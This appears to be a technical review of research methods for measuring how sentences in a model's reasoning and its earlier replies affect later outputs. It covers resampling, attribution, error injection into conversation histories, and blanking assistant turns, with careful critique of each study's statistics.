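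Light smoothing of the counts wouldn't explain the gap. In the yes/no example, adding one imaginary rollout to each outcome lowers the average only from 0.01 to 0.0096. Pooling could explain it, but lowering the average to 0.002 would take about 500 rollouts on each side with two common outcomes, and about 2,500 with six, unless the outcomes hardly varied. The paper's formula specifies neither smoothing nor pooling, so anyone who wants to compare the numbers should start with the code that Macar and colleagues published.

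An experimenter can also measure the bias without new rollouts by pooling the two batches, splitting them at random into groups of the original sizes, and calculating the divergence between the groups. The average over many such splits is the divergence expected from chance with that amount of data.

### One redraw per sentence, pooled over many traces

An experimenter studying a kind of sentence rather than one particular sentence can spread the rollouts over many traces. Macar and colleagues did this in a study of how Qwen3-8B decides whether to offer applicants an interview for a mid-level IT job. The name on each résumé suggested a Black or White man or woman, and the rest of the résumé stayed the same. The researchers chose eight résumé prompts on which the model's decisions varied, with an average yes rate of 46%.

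For each résumé and name, they generated 500 traces and resampled only once from each sentence. They then sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by similarity of meaning, after replacing names and pronouns with neutral words. The effect of a cluster C is an average over the sentences in it:

effect(C) = average of [ P(yes | trace up to and including the sentence) − P(yes | trace up to just before it) ]

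With one rollout on each side, the measured difference for a single sentence can only be −1, 0 or +1, which is nearly useless on its own. But the differences are signed, so their errors cancel when averaged over many sentences. If the decisions are evenly split and the errors are independent, the average over a cluster of 1,250 sentences has a standard error of 2 percentage points. Averaging wouldn't cancel the errors in this way for a KL divergence calculated separately for each sentence.

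For traces of equal length, running one rollout per sentence over 500 traces takes about as much compute as running 100 per sentence over five. Using 500 traces keeps the result from depending on which five the researchers happened to pick.

Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified were among those that pushed the model hardest toward "no". Information unrelated to IT, such as being bilingual, often hurt the candidate's chances too. The study also shows that correlations can mislead. Traces with the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" nearly always ended in a "no", but the sentence had a minuscule effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

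Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for White men tended to raise the chance of an interview, though the correlation was weak (0.25). In a separate regression, the presence or absence of various kinds of sentence accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between these two groups. This is weaker evidence of causation because the regression used no resampling. If the kinds of sentence included statements of the verdict, those statements would account for much of the gap without having caused any of it.

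Pooling hides the effects of individual sentences. A remark about seniority might help in one trace and hurt in another, leaving the cluster's average near zero. To check for this, an experimenter could pick a few sentences from one cluster, run 100 rollouts on each side of each sentence, and see how widely the effects vary.

### Scoring existing text without generating more

AttriCoT, the method from *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, needs no rollouts. The experimenter divides the prompt and the model's output into units, such as sentences or paragraphs, and removes one unit at a time. After each removal, the experimenter runs the model once over the remaining text (a single forward pass) to get the probability of every later token. A regression then converts the changes in log probability into a score for each pair of units.

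In the default version, the score is the drop in a later unit's average log probability per token. For example, if removing a plan lowers this average for a later calculation from −0.5 to −0.8, the plan scores 0.3 for that calculation, which means a typical token in it is about 26% less likely without the plan.

The number of passes grows in proportion to the number of units. For a trace of 144 sentences, the model would read about 600,000 tokens and generate none, whereas resampling would generate 30 million. But the later text stays fixed, so the scores measure only direct effects.

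The paper tests AttriCoT by removing the units it ranks highest, up to a fifth of the preceding units, and measuring how far the log probability of the later text falls. On grade-school mathematics, this score was 3% to 19% higher for AttriCoT than for an adapted version of Bogdan and colleagues' masking method, depending on the model. On logic puzzles the scores were much closer, and masking scored slightly higher for one of the four models. Both methods removed the same units and needed about the same number of passes, but they measured different quantities. The test used the quantity that AttriCoT measures, so some advantage for AttriCoT was to be expected.

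The paper doesn't compare AttriCoT with resampling, so we don't know how well AttriCoT identifies the sentences that change a final answer. Bogdan and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.20) between masking and resampling, which is a reason not to assume that it identifies them well.

Removing random pairs of units as well doubled the number of passes but improved the score on grade-school mathematics by less than 1%. Removing pairs could reveal sentences that duplicate each other, but 144 units form 10,296 pairs, so a random sample of 144 pairs has only a 1.4% chance of including any given pair. The regression also assumes that effects add up, an assumption that fails when either of two sentences would be enough on its own.

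Even so, the method takes little enough compute to map thousands of traces. In the paper's traces, a step's influence on later steps fell quickly over the first few steps and then leveled off into a long tail. The prompt mattered most at the start, lost influence as the model built up its own reasoning, and regained some in the second half of the trace. The paper suggests, but does not test, that the model was checking its answer against the question at that stage.

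### Replaying a random selection of an agent's decisions

For agents, each rollout also requires tool calls and a restored environment. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) reduced this overhead while training a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching and reading documents. They wanted to measure each decision's credit, meaning how much more often the agent succeeded after the action it chose than after an alternative.

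A small predictor first estimates the credit of every decision. The software then selects some decisions at random, each with a known probability q, and favors those where a replay is cheap and an error in the prediction would matter most for training. For each selected decision, it restores the environment twice, runs the chosen action once and an alternative once, and lets the same model finish both runs. The final estimate is

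corrected credit = predicted credit + (observed difference − predicted credit) / q

for the selected decisions. The others keep their predicted credit.

Dividing by q, the chance that a decision is replayed, makes up for the decisions that were skipped. Suppose q is 10% and the predictor gives a decision a credit of 0.1, but in a replay the chosen action would succeed and the alternative would fail, a difference of 1. The corrected credit is 0.1 + 0.9/0.1 = 9.1 if the software selects the decision and 0.1 if it doesn't. These average to the correct value, 0.1 × 9.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1. But neither is a sensible estimate for that decision, since 9.1 is above the maximum possible credit of 1 and 0.1 is far too low.

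Meng and colleagues replayed about 14% of decisions and generated 1.9 times as many tokens as they would have without replay. At the same average number of tokens per replay, replaying every decision once would have taken roughly 7.6 times as many tokens as running without replay. The real figure would probably be higher, since the software tended to select replays that needed fewer tokens.

In an artificial environment where they could calculate every decision's true credit, correction reduced the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067. They also built a reference for 128 decisions from real question-answering runs, using 4,096 pairs of continuations for each. The corrected credits had rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.96 with this reference on the two sets of questions.

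Those figures are for averages over 256 repetitions of the whole selection procedure. If the software replayed 14% of decisions each time, each decision was replayed about 35 times on average. A single repetition is much noisier. In one set of 16,000 decisions, the corrected credits had a standard deviation of about 1.4, though true values lie between −1 and 1. The largest 1% of contributions made up 26% of the total weight in a training update.

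Training can tolerate this noise because it averages over many decisions and updates. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several linked facts, the agent trained with the correction gave a correct answer with complete evidence 56.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for an agent trained with the same access to replays but without the correction. When Meng and colleagues compared a single update with and without the correction, using identical replay records, the difference was too small to detect. A researcher explaining one failed run has only that run's decisions, and would have to replay each important one many times.

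## Putting errors into a model's past answers

Agents are more likely to make a mistake right after making another. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that on software engineering tasks, 40.4% of steps were wrong after a wrong step, compared with 3.0% after a correct one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a smaller gap within reasoning traces, with error rates of 8.9% after a wrong step and 3.1% after a correct one.

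Such clusters could appear even if no mistake caused another, because some tasks are harder than others. To find out whether mistakes cause more mistakes, an experimenter has to set how many the history contains, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* did to test for self-conditioning.

### A running total

The researchers wanted a task so simple that poor planning or missing knowledge couldn't explain a failure. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user gives one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

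The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If a model gets each update right with probability p, the share of runs with no mistake after t turns is pᵗ, so this result implies an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn. The models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. They struggled to do both while keeping a running total, and their accuracy fell as the run went on.

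Turn accuracy scores only the latest update. A reply is correct if it equals the previous reply plus the new number, even if the previous reply was wrong. Suppose the total should be 57, the history shows 67, and the next word is worth −64. Turn accuracy then counts a reply of 3 as correct and a reply of −7, the true total, as wrong.

This rule keeps one early error from making every later turn count as wrong. A model that gets each update right 99% of the time would have the true total at turn 100 in only about 37% of runs, so a score based on the true total would fall steeply even though the model's accuracy per update stayed the same.

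However, the rule penalizes a model for correcting the total. This probably had little effect on models that answered without reasoning. Even much larger models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers when given several words in one turn, so they couldn't have recalculated a hundred-turn total.

### Separating length from errors

Turn accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because it fills up with mistakes. In an ordinary run, both happen together. The researchers separated them by replacing the model's past replies with artificial ones in the same format and choosing what share of these were wrong. If A(t, e) is the turn accuracy at turn t when a share e of the earlier replies is wrong, the total drop splits into two parts:

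A(1) − A(100, e) = [A(1) − A(100, 0)] + [A(100, 0) − A(100, e)]

The first bracket is the drop that occurs even with an error-free history, which the researchers attribute to length. The second compares two histories of the same length, so it measures the effect of the errors. For example, if a model scored 98% at turn 1, 90% at turn 100 after an error-free history, and 60% at turn 100 after a history with half the replies wrong, length would account for 8 points of the drop and errors for 30. (These figures are invented.)

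Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even when every earlier reply was correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong replies rose. Length alone reduced accuracy less in larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but wrong replies lowered their accuracy too. The researchers describe self-conditioning as increasing with model size, though part of that increase may occur only because a model that starts near 100% has more accuracy to lose.

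They suggest that the effect is related to in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input. A hundred wrong replies are also examples, and larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern they are given. *Shaking the foundations* gives a similar reason to expect that a model will treat its own past behavior as evidence about the task.

If this explanation is right, the error-free baseline may itself help the model, because it contains about a hundred correct examples. That would make the effect of length look smaller than it is. The most extreme histories are off-policy, since a model that gets 95% of its updates right would almost never get a hundred wrong in a row, so results from histories with a small share of errors are a better guide to ordinary runs.

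*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of models' real mistakes by having nine models play a controller for 36 turns, continuing either from their own earlier replies or from the correct ones. With lightly worded prompts, the replies were equally good with either history. With an over-specified prompt, models that continued from their own replies got worse within the first ten turns and never recovered, while those given the correct history stayed level throughout. One model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handoff to another facility, but produced the handoff correctly when the correct history was restored. A model's own mistakes can therefore make its later replies worse, but how much they matter depends on the prompt.

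### Forgetting and rechecking

If past mistakes cause new ones, hiding them should help. A variant of the running-total experiment used a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context. Gemma3 12B did better with smaller windows. However, a smaller window also shortens the context, so this test no longer separates the effect of past mistakes from the effect of context length. A sliding window also suits this task unusually well, because the model needs only the last total and the next word's number. For an agent, dropping the early turns might remove its instructions.

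The researchers also told models to check the previous total at every turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but the checks filled their context window sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

### Whether thinking removes the effect

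Without those checks, the Qwen3 models with thinking turned on had about the same accuracy at turn 100 no matter how much of the history was wrong, even when all of it was. In this mode, the model reasons before each reply, and the software deletes that reasoning from the history before the next turn.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* offers two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for a correct answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or deleting the earlier reasoning may have let them approach each turn afresh.

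Training can't be the whole explanation, because the same Qwen3 models did show the effect with thinking turned off. Training may have changed what the models do while they reason, but it didn't make them insensitive to wrong replies in general.

The researchers also tested step-by-step reasoning in Gemma3 models, whose accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. This doesn't settle the question either, because the Gemma3 and Qwen3 tests differed both in how the models had learned to reason and in whether their earlier reasoning stayed in the history. The researchers had to leave it in for the Gemma3 models, which stopped reasoning without it. This made errors harder to inject. Correct reasoning followed by a wrong total would be inconsistent, so the researchers used a program to write flawed reasoning that matched the wrong total.

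A cleaner experiment would use Qwen3 with thinking turned on, keep the earlier thinking in one condition and delete it in the other, and vary the share of errors in both. Two studies from 2026 compared keeping and deleting earlier reasoning but didn't vary the share of errors. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks that required tool calls over two to eight turns. They deleted the reasoning from earlier turns but kept the actions and their results. The effect on success rate ranged from a gain of 3.9 points to a loss of 51.3 points, depending on the model, and the number of parameters didn't predict the effect.

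*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping earlier reasoning in the context improved the results of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by about 3% to 5% on tasks from the same benchmark. Qwen3 models therefore make some use of their old reasoning when it is available, so its deletion is plausibly part of the explanation. But neither study planted errors, so we don't know whether mistakes carry over through old reasoning.

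Some earlier mistakes can lower a model's accuracy even when it thinks before answering. In *Contextual Drag*, reasoning models received one or two failed attempts at a problem, with instructions to check each attempt before writing a new solution. On a set of hard competition problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 65% with no attempt in the context to 41% with one and 30% with two. On a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, it fell from 78% to 43% and then 25%. The strongest models lost much less. On 13 problems from another competition, one failed attempt lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2% to 90.4%. These drops are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

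Recognizing that an earlier attempt was wrong didn't always prevent it from hurting a model's performance. In responses where the model had correctly judged the failed attempt to be wrong, two Nemotron models did about as well as they did with no attempt in the context, or better, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. Selecting these responses should have favored good ones, which makes the remaining drop more convincing. GPT-OSS-20B also became less accurate when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, whereas a majority vote over independent attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

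In the main tests, the failed attempts came from a few of the stronger open models and appeared in the prompt, so the model being tested hadn't always written them. Putting them in the prompt probably doesn't explain the harm. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *The Self-Correction Illusion* that models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was labeled as coming from an outside source than when it was labeled as the model's own thinking.

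A more likely explanation is what the mistakes contained. A failed attempt includes a whole line of reasoning about the problem, and on the puzzle the models' new solutions were structurally closer to the failed attempt than solutions written without it were. In the running-total task, the earlier replies were bare numbers, with no reasoning to imitate. Thinking may therefore protect a model from a pattern of wrong answers but not from bad reasoning. Training aimed at the problem might help. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning in which a model's answer after a long conversation is judged against its answer when given the full instructions in a single turn.

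### A counter that stays wrong

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, used a simpler running value, the number of records so far. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message, and began each reply with this count. It also had to add two numbers, copy some text and report any record whose code had appeared before. Its earlier replies stayed in the context.

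In 20 runs totaling 8,000 replies, the model never got the counter wrong, but it got worse at recognizing duplicates. The chance of a first such mistake rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second, partly because duplicates of much earlier records could only appear late. The rate also rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistakes of any kind, so the model's own mistakes aren't needed to explain the increase. But that check included only five late errors.

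Serval then edited one reply in the history around step 100, raising the model's counter by 10, and continued the run to step 200. In all 20 runs, the counter was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps after the edit. In a second set of 20 runs, Serval added a reminder of the true count before each later message. The counter returned to the true value in every run, usually at the next step.

At first sight, this is a stronger case of self-conditioning than the running total, since one wrong number determined the counter in every run. But the model didn't make any new mistakes on the steps that Serval checked. It added one each time, correctly, to a number that was wrong. Suppose the hundredth reply should say 100 and the edited history says 110. The two scoring rules then disagree about the next reply:

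| Next reply | Compared with the true count (Serval) | Compared with the previous reply (turn accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Wrong | Correct |
| 101 | Correct | Wrong |
| 112 | Wrong | Wrong |

Under turn accuracy, Serval's runs without a reminder would score 100% on the steps checked and show no sign of self-conditioning. Under Serval's rule, a model keeping a running total would be wrong on nearly every turn after its first error, even if it made no more errors. Both experiments show that a model's earlier output affects its later output, but in Serval's a wrong value persists, while in the running-total experiment wrong values make the model less reliable at the next update.

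The distinction also changes what the result for thinking models means. The researchers noticed that these models didn't refer back to their earlier replies while thinking. This is puzzling, because a model that added up all hundred numbers again would reach the true total, and turn accuracy counts that as wrong if the previous reply was wrong. The models scored well even after a history of wrong replies, so they presumably started from the latest total and ignored the ones before it. If so, thinking prevented new mistakes but didn't correct the old one, so the final total was still wrong.

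Carrying the value forward isn't necessarily a fault. As Serval points out, the model was instructed to do so, and recounting a hundred records without reasoning would have been difficult. The result is also specific to one small model and a very easy update. Adding one is simpler than looking up a two-digit number and adding it, which may be why the model updated the counter reliably but not the running total.

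A single correction may not be enough to fix a wrong value. In another experiment, Serval put irrelevant text before every message, and the counter went wrong in 15 of 20 runs within 200 steps. It never went wrong when each message was also preceded by an exact reminder, but neutral text of the same length did not prevent errors. When Serval gave the reminder only once, just after the first mistake, the counter never recovered in five of the 15 runs, recovered and stayed correct to the end in four, and recovered for at least five steps before failing again in another four. In one more run it recovered only briefly, and the last had too few steps left to judge. The irrelevant text continued throughout, so some of the relapses may be new errors caused by that text rather than returns to the old value.

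Newer models can carry much more complicated values. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b calculate MD5, a standard function that turns data into a short code, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The model had to carry four 32-bit values in its context from call to call. It returned the correct code in most of the runs it completed. An error in an intermediate value almost always changes the final code, so this test, like Serval's, compares the final result with the correct one. If the calls were equally reliable and independent, the model would need over 99.6% accuracy on each to succeed in more than half of runs.

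### Mistakes that also change the world

Evidence that agents condition on their own mistakes in more realistic tasks is mostly observational. For an appendix to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the researchers read other people's notes on failed agent runs and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 48% of failures on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based simulation), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 20% on GAIA (questions that require research and tools). One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. It may have been following its own bad example, or the product may have been hard to find. The researchers acknowledge that judging whether a step is correct in such tasks is subjective. They also didn't edit any histories, so these percentages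 can't establish that earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a more direct test on small models. At the same decision point, the models produced a particular failing tool call word for word on 19% of items when the context already contained the call and its error message, and on 0% when it didn't.

In the running-total task, the total exists only in the conversation, so correcting the history corrects everything. But an agent's mistakes can also change files, databases or accounts, and a developer who removes the mistakes from the agent's history doesn't undo those changes. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this kind of edit.

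The researchers took 319 saved states from a planning task in which an agent had entered a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. The score was the share of the next few unfinished entries that held the right value at the end, including the wrong entry if it was among them. With the original history, the score was 50%. When the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value, the score fell to 44%. When they left the mistake visible and added a note identifying and correcting it, the score was 66%, compared with 51% for a neutral note.

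Both edits showed the model the correct value, so copying from the context can't explain why one helped and the other hurt. The rewritten history may have made the entry look finished, so that the model didn't return to it, but this can explain only part of the loss, since most of it came from other entries. The note and the rewritten action also differed in position, apparent author and whether they implied that work remained, any of which could have contributed.

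A second experiment varied the agent's environment as well as its history. The researchers stopped an agent just after it had written to a database, kept or undid the change, and separately edited the history to show that the write had succeeded or failed. When the change had been undone, a false record of success lowered the task completion rate to 28%, from 45% with a true record of failure. When the change had been kept, a true record of success raised the rate to 49%, from 38% with a false record of failure.

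In the planning task, neither model was continuing its own work, so the results show how models respond to an agent's history in general, not specifically to their own. In the database task, GPT-5.5 continued its own runs, and the effect of the report depended on the environment in the same way. An experimenter who gives an agent an error-free history therefore has to correct the environment too. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of a false record with the effect of fewer mistakes in the context.

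## Blanking the assistant's turns in recorded conversations

An ordinary chat has no database to restore, so its history is easier to edit than an agent's. Researchers can take a finished conversation, keep the user's messages, and shorten, blank or remove the assistant's earlier replies before the model answers again. Blanking measures the combined effect, helpful and harmful, of the replies the model actually gave, whereas injecting errors tests how it responds to a history worse than its own.

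### Real conversations with most of the history gone

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took 350 conversations of 5 to 10 rounds from two public collections of chatbot logs. Four models (Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2) answered the users' messages again with different versions of the history:

- the full history
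- all the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply
- only the exchange just before the current message
- all the user's messages, with "[Response provided]" in place of each reply
- only the current message

GPT-5 compared each answer with the one written from the full history, judging quality and whether the answer stayed on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these judgments and agreed with 74 of them on quality.

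Summaries and the latest exchange alone were each comparable to the full history for all four models on staying on topic and for three of the four on quality, often with about an eighth of the context. Blanking every reply was comparable for only two models on topic and one on quality, and the current message alone was never comparable. The standard for "comparable" was lenient. It allowed a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the two confidence intervals, so a small loss could still pass.

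One reason for the small loss is that many messages don't depend on the earlier replies. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as new requests that stand alone, such as "Describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film". Another 30.5% were follow-ups with concrete feedback, which a model can often act on using only the user's messages. The remaining 33.1% were follow-ups without such feedback. The finding therefore depends partly on how people use chatbots and may not carry over to a long task in which every step builds on the last.

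The main experiment also gives only indirect evidence of self-conditioning, because the replies came from the logs, so GPT-5.2 was often reading what GPT-4 had written. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with each model's own replies in the history, the results were more favorable to blanking. The DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B did better without their replies, though the DeepSeek model did slightly better with them when the judge saw only final answers and no reasoning. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still wrote better answers with their replies in the history.

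Unlike the full history, the blanked condition also included an instruction that explained the placeholders and told the model to focus only on the latest message. That instruction could by itself help a model stay on topic, or make it neglect an earlier requirement.

### Mistakes that later replies inherit

For a test with right and wrong answers, Huang and colleagues used 103 arithmetic problems from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). That benchmark splits a complete instruction into pieces, and a simulated user reveals at most one piece per turn. The 15 models tested in that paper scored 39% lower on average than when they got the whole instruction at once, partly because they answered too early and then relied on their wrong attempts. When Huang and colleagues blanked the model's earlier replies, accuracy partly recovered.

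In one problem, John cuts planks from an 80-foot tree. Qwen3-4B assumed the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and gave its volume as 44.2 cubic feet. Over the next four turns, it worked from that volume to 35.4 usable cubic feet, 16.3 logs, 81.5 planks and $97.80. When its earlier replies were blanked, it gave the right answer, $96.

The model miscalculated the cylinder's volume and used the wrong figure in every later reply. That mistake caused most of the damage, although Huang and colleagues blame the invented diameter. The diameter should have canceled out. A cylinder of that size has a volume of about 43.6 cubic feet, and 80% of that makes exactly 16 four-foot logs. Inventing the cylinder contributed to the error by giving the model an unnecessary calculation to get wrong.

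GPT-5.2 made a different kind of mistake in a problem about how much tea there was at the start of a party. Told that four students drank 1.5 quarts each, it gave a complete answer of 4 gallons. The next message added 16 students who drank 2 quarts each. The model recalculated with only the new group and got 10.5 gallons. When its earlier replies were blanked, it counted both groups and got the correct answer, 12 gallons.

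Huang and colleagues estimated how common such problems are by having Claude Haiku 4.5 read 729 of GPT-5.2's replies in the real conversations. Haiku flagged 104 of them (14.3%) for harmful carryover from earlier replies. The most common type was sticking to an earlier task or storyline after the user had changed it.

They then took the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier assistant turns with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge flagged none of the new replies. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the definition of carryover nearly guarantees it. An error can't carry over from an earlier reply that is no longer there. Some flags might also have vanished if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history. A better comparison would count all serious errors, whatever their source, under both histories.

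### Replacing every reply with "Acknowledged"

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on the same benchmark in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They used 627 instructions in six task families: function calls, code, database queries, arithmetic, describing data in words, and summarizing documents. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token.

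Each model first went through the conversation normally. Li and colleagues then replaced all its replies except the last with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user messages, and had the model write the final reply again. The effect is the new reply's score minus the original reply's score, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

Blanking the assistant's turns raised scores by an average of 0.027 across 2,973 conversations (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041), so the models' earlier replies were slightly harmful on balance. The effect was much larger on some tasks, with blanking raising scores on function calls by 0.223 and lowering scores on code by 0.133. Four of the five models scored higher with blanking, but DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.149 lower.

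*Breaking Contextual Inertia* offers a possible explanation. It reports that models stick to their earlier reasoning about equally strongly whether it was good or bad. If so, blanking should help on tasks where early replies are mostly bad guesses and hurt where they are mostly useful drafts. Function calls and code could differ in this way, though Li and colleagues didn't test whether they do.

The placeholder itself may also lower scores. The running-total experiments suggest that models continue patterns in their history, so a model that sees several requests in a row answered with "Acknowledged" may give the same reply to the final one. That reply would score zero on most of these tasks. Counting such replies would show whether they explain any of DeepSeek's loss.

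On the four task families scored as pass or fail, blanking turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). The first percentage is larger partly because there were fewer failures than successes before blanking. The success rate rose from 69.1% to 74.7%.

Chance can also change a conversation's outcome. If a model generated its final reply again from an unchanged history, the old and new replies would be two draws from the same distribution, so on average as many failures would become successes as the reverse. Since 195 successes became failures after the edit, up to about 195 of the 303 changes from failure to success could be due to chance. Explaining the surplus of 108 requires an effect of the edit.

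The true effect is probably larger than this surplus, because the model rewrote only one reply, at temperature 0, which limits random variation. The drop on code is also evidence that some of the spoiled successes reflect real harm.

### Same length, no content

Blanking removes the content of the assistant's replies, but it also shortens the context, and models often do worse with long contexts. Li and colleagues therefore added a condition in which they repeated "Acknowledged" until each placeholder had as many words as the reply it replaced. They chose 300 conversations before seeing any results from this condition, and 264 gave usable scores.

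The short placeholder raised scores in this group by 0.069, and the long one by 0.068. A shorter context therefore can't explain most of the gain. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two placeholders is −0.039 to +0.035, so the test could have missed a length effect as large as the overall average of 0.027.

Matching word counts only roughly matches length, because models read tokens and a line of code can contain many tokens but few spaces. A hundred repetitions of one word are also easier to ignore than a hundred words of real text. Huang and colleagues' filler, taken from Wikipedia articles and unrelated code, is harder to ignore, but they used it only on replies that a judge had already flagged. Running Li and colleagues' test with that filler would combine the strengths of both.

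### One turn at a time

Blanking every reply doesn't show which one mattered, so Li and colleagues' second method, Turn Surgery, blanks a single reply and keeps everything before it. The model then rewrites each later reply, with the user messages kept as recorded. They repeated this for each reply except the last.

Li and colleagues applied this method to conversations that had gone badly. On pass-or-fail tasks, this meant the model had succeeded when given the whole instruction but failed when given it in pieces. On the other two task families, it meant the score had dropped by at least 0.10 when the instruction came in pieces. From the 977 conversations that qualified, they selected 237 spread across models and tasks. These gave 1,440 usable edits, or about six per conversation.

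At least one edit raised the final score in 151 conversations, or 63.7%. With every conversation weighted equally, blanking helped at 31.5% of positions, hurt at 10.8% and made no difference at 57.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to history is widespread across conversations but limited to certain turns.

The 63.7% combines two very different results. Li and colleagues report the pass-or-fail conversations separately, and subtraction gives the rest:

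| Scoring | Conversations | At least one edit helped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 157 | 76 | 48.4% |
| Graded | 80 | 75 | 93.8% |
| All | 237 | 151 | 63.7% |

On the graded tasks, a model describes data or summarizes documents, and any increase in the score counts as help. Almost any rewording changes the score a little, so six tries on a conversation chosen for its low score are almost certain to produce at least one improvement. Ignoring changes of 0.01 or less removes only three of the 75. The 48.4% is therefore more informative.

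The comparison between helpful and harmful edits is also lopsided, because the pass-or-fail conversations had all failed and no edit could lower their scores. Every harmful edit must have come from the 80 graded conversations, which implies that blanking lowered the score at about 32% of the positions in them.

A reply may have influenced the model even if blanking it makes no difference. In the tree problem, blanking the reply that gave 35.4 usable cubic feet would leave the wrong volume of 44.2 in the previous reply, and the model could work out 35.4 again. As with single sentences of reasoning, a mistake that appears in two places can remain when either one is removed.

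### How far luck could go

Some of the 157 conversations probably failed by bad luck, and each got about six chances to turn out better. If every new attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, whatever the edit, the chance of at least one success in six is

1 − (1 − p)⁶

This is 26% when p is 5%, and 47% when p is 10%. So if these conversations succeeded on one rerun in ten with nothing changed, nearly half of them would appear to have a turn whose removal fixes them. The chance probably varies between conversations, which lowers the figure. If half the conversations had a 20% chance and the others none, the average would still be 10%, but only 37% of the conversations would show a success.

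Runs of the same conversation can differ even at temperature 0. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* measured the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction. With both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0, the gap was around 30 points when the instruction came in pieces. It was 3 to 7 points when two versions of GPT-4o got the whole instruction at once. One different token in an early reply can change everything after it. Fixing the user messages removes part of this variation, but the model's own replies can still diverge.

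Li and colleagues' repeatability test also shows that chance changes outcomes in this setup. For 60 conversations, they took the edit with the largest effect and ran it twice more with the same settings. All three runs agreed on whether the edit helped, hurt or made no difference in 43 cases (71.7%). In the other 17, one run disagreed with the other two. Because these edits were chosen for their large first results, those results were the most likely to have been inflated by chance, so the test doesn't give the error rate for all 1,440 edits.

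In 100 of the 151 conversations that improved, more than one edit helped. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that influence is spread over several turns. But a conversation that failed by bad luck would also recover at several positions, because each edit gives it another chance.

The effect of an edit had almost no correlation with its distance from the end (−0.005), which suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation. An edit further from the end makes the model rewrite more replies, so chance should have more influence on the result. Li and colleagues also found that, in Qwen3-14B, helpful edits changed the model's later internal states more than edits that made no difference. Luck could still explain this second finding, because a rerun that succeeds by chance also has to produce different text, which would change the internal states too.

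### The missing unedited rerun

Li and colleagues score every edit against the original recorded run and report no rerun with the history left intact. Canale and Soulis used such a control for agents, called a placebo replay, which here would mean restoring the original reply instead of blanking it. If the restored runs almost never succeeded, nearly all of the 48.4% would be due to the edits. If about half of the conversations recovered at least once in six restored runs, the experiment would give no evidence that any particular reply had caused a failure. Adding one restored run per edit would roughly double the compute. Testing only the most promising edits against restored runs, with fresh samples, would take less compute and would also correct for the bias from selecting edits that did well the first time.

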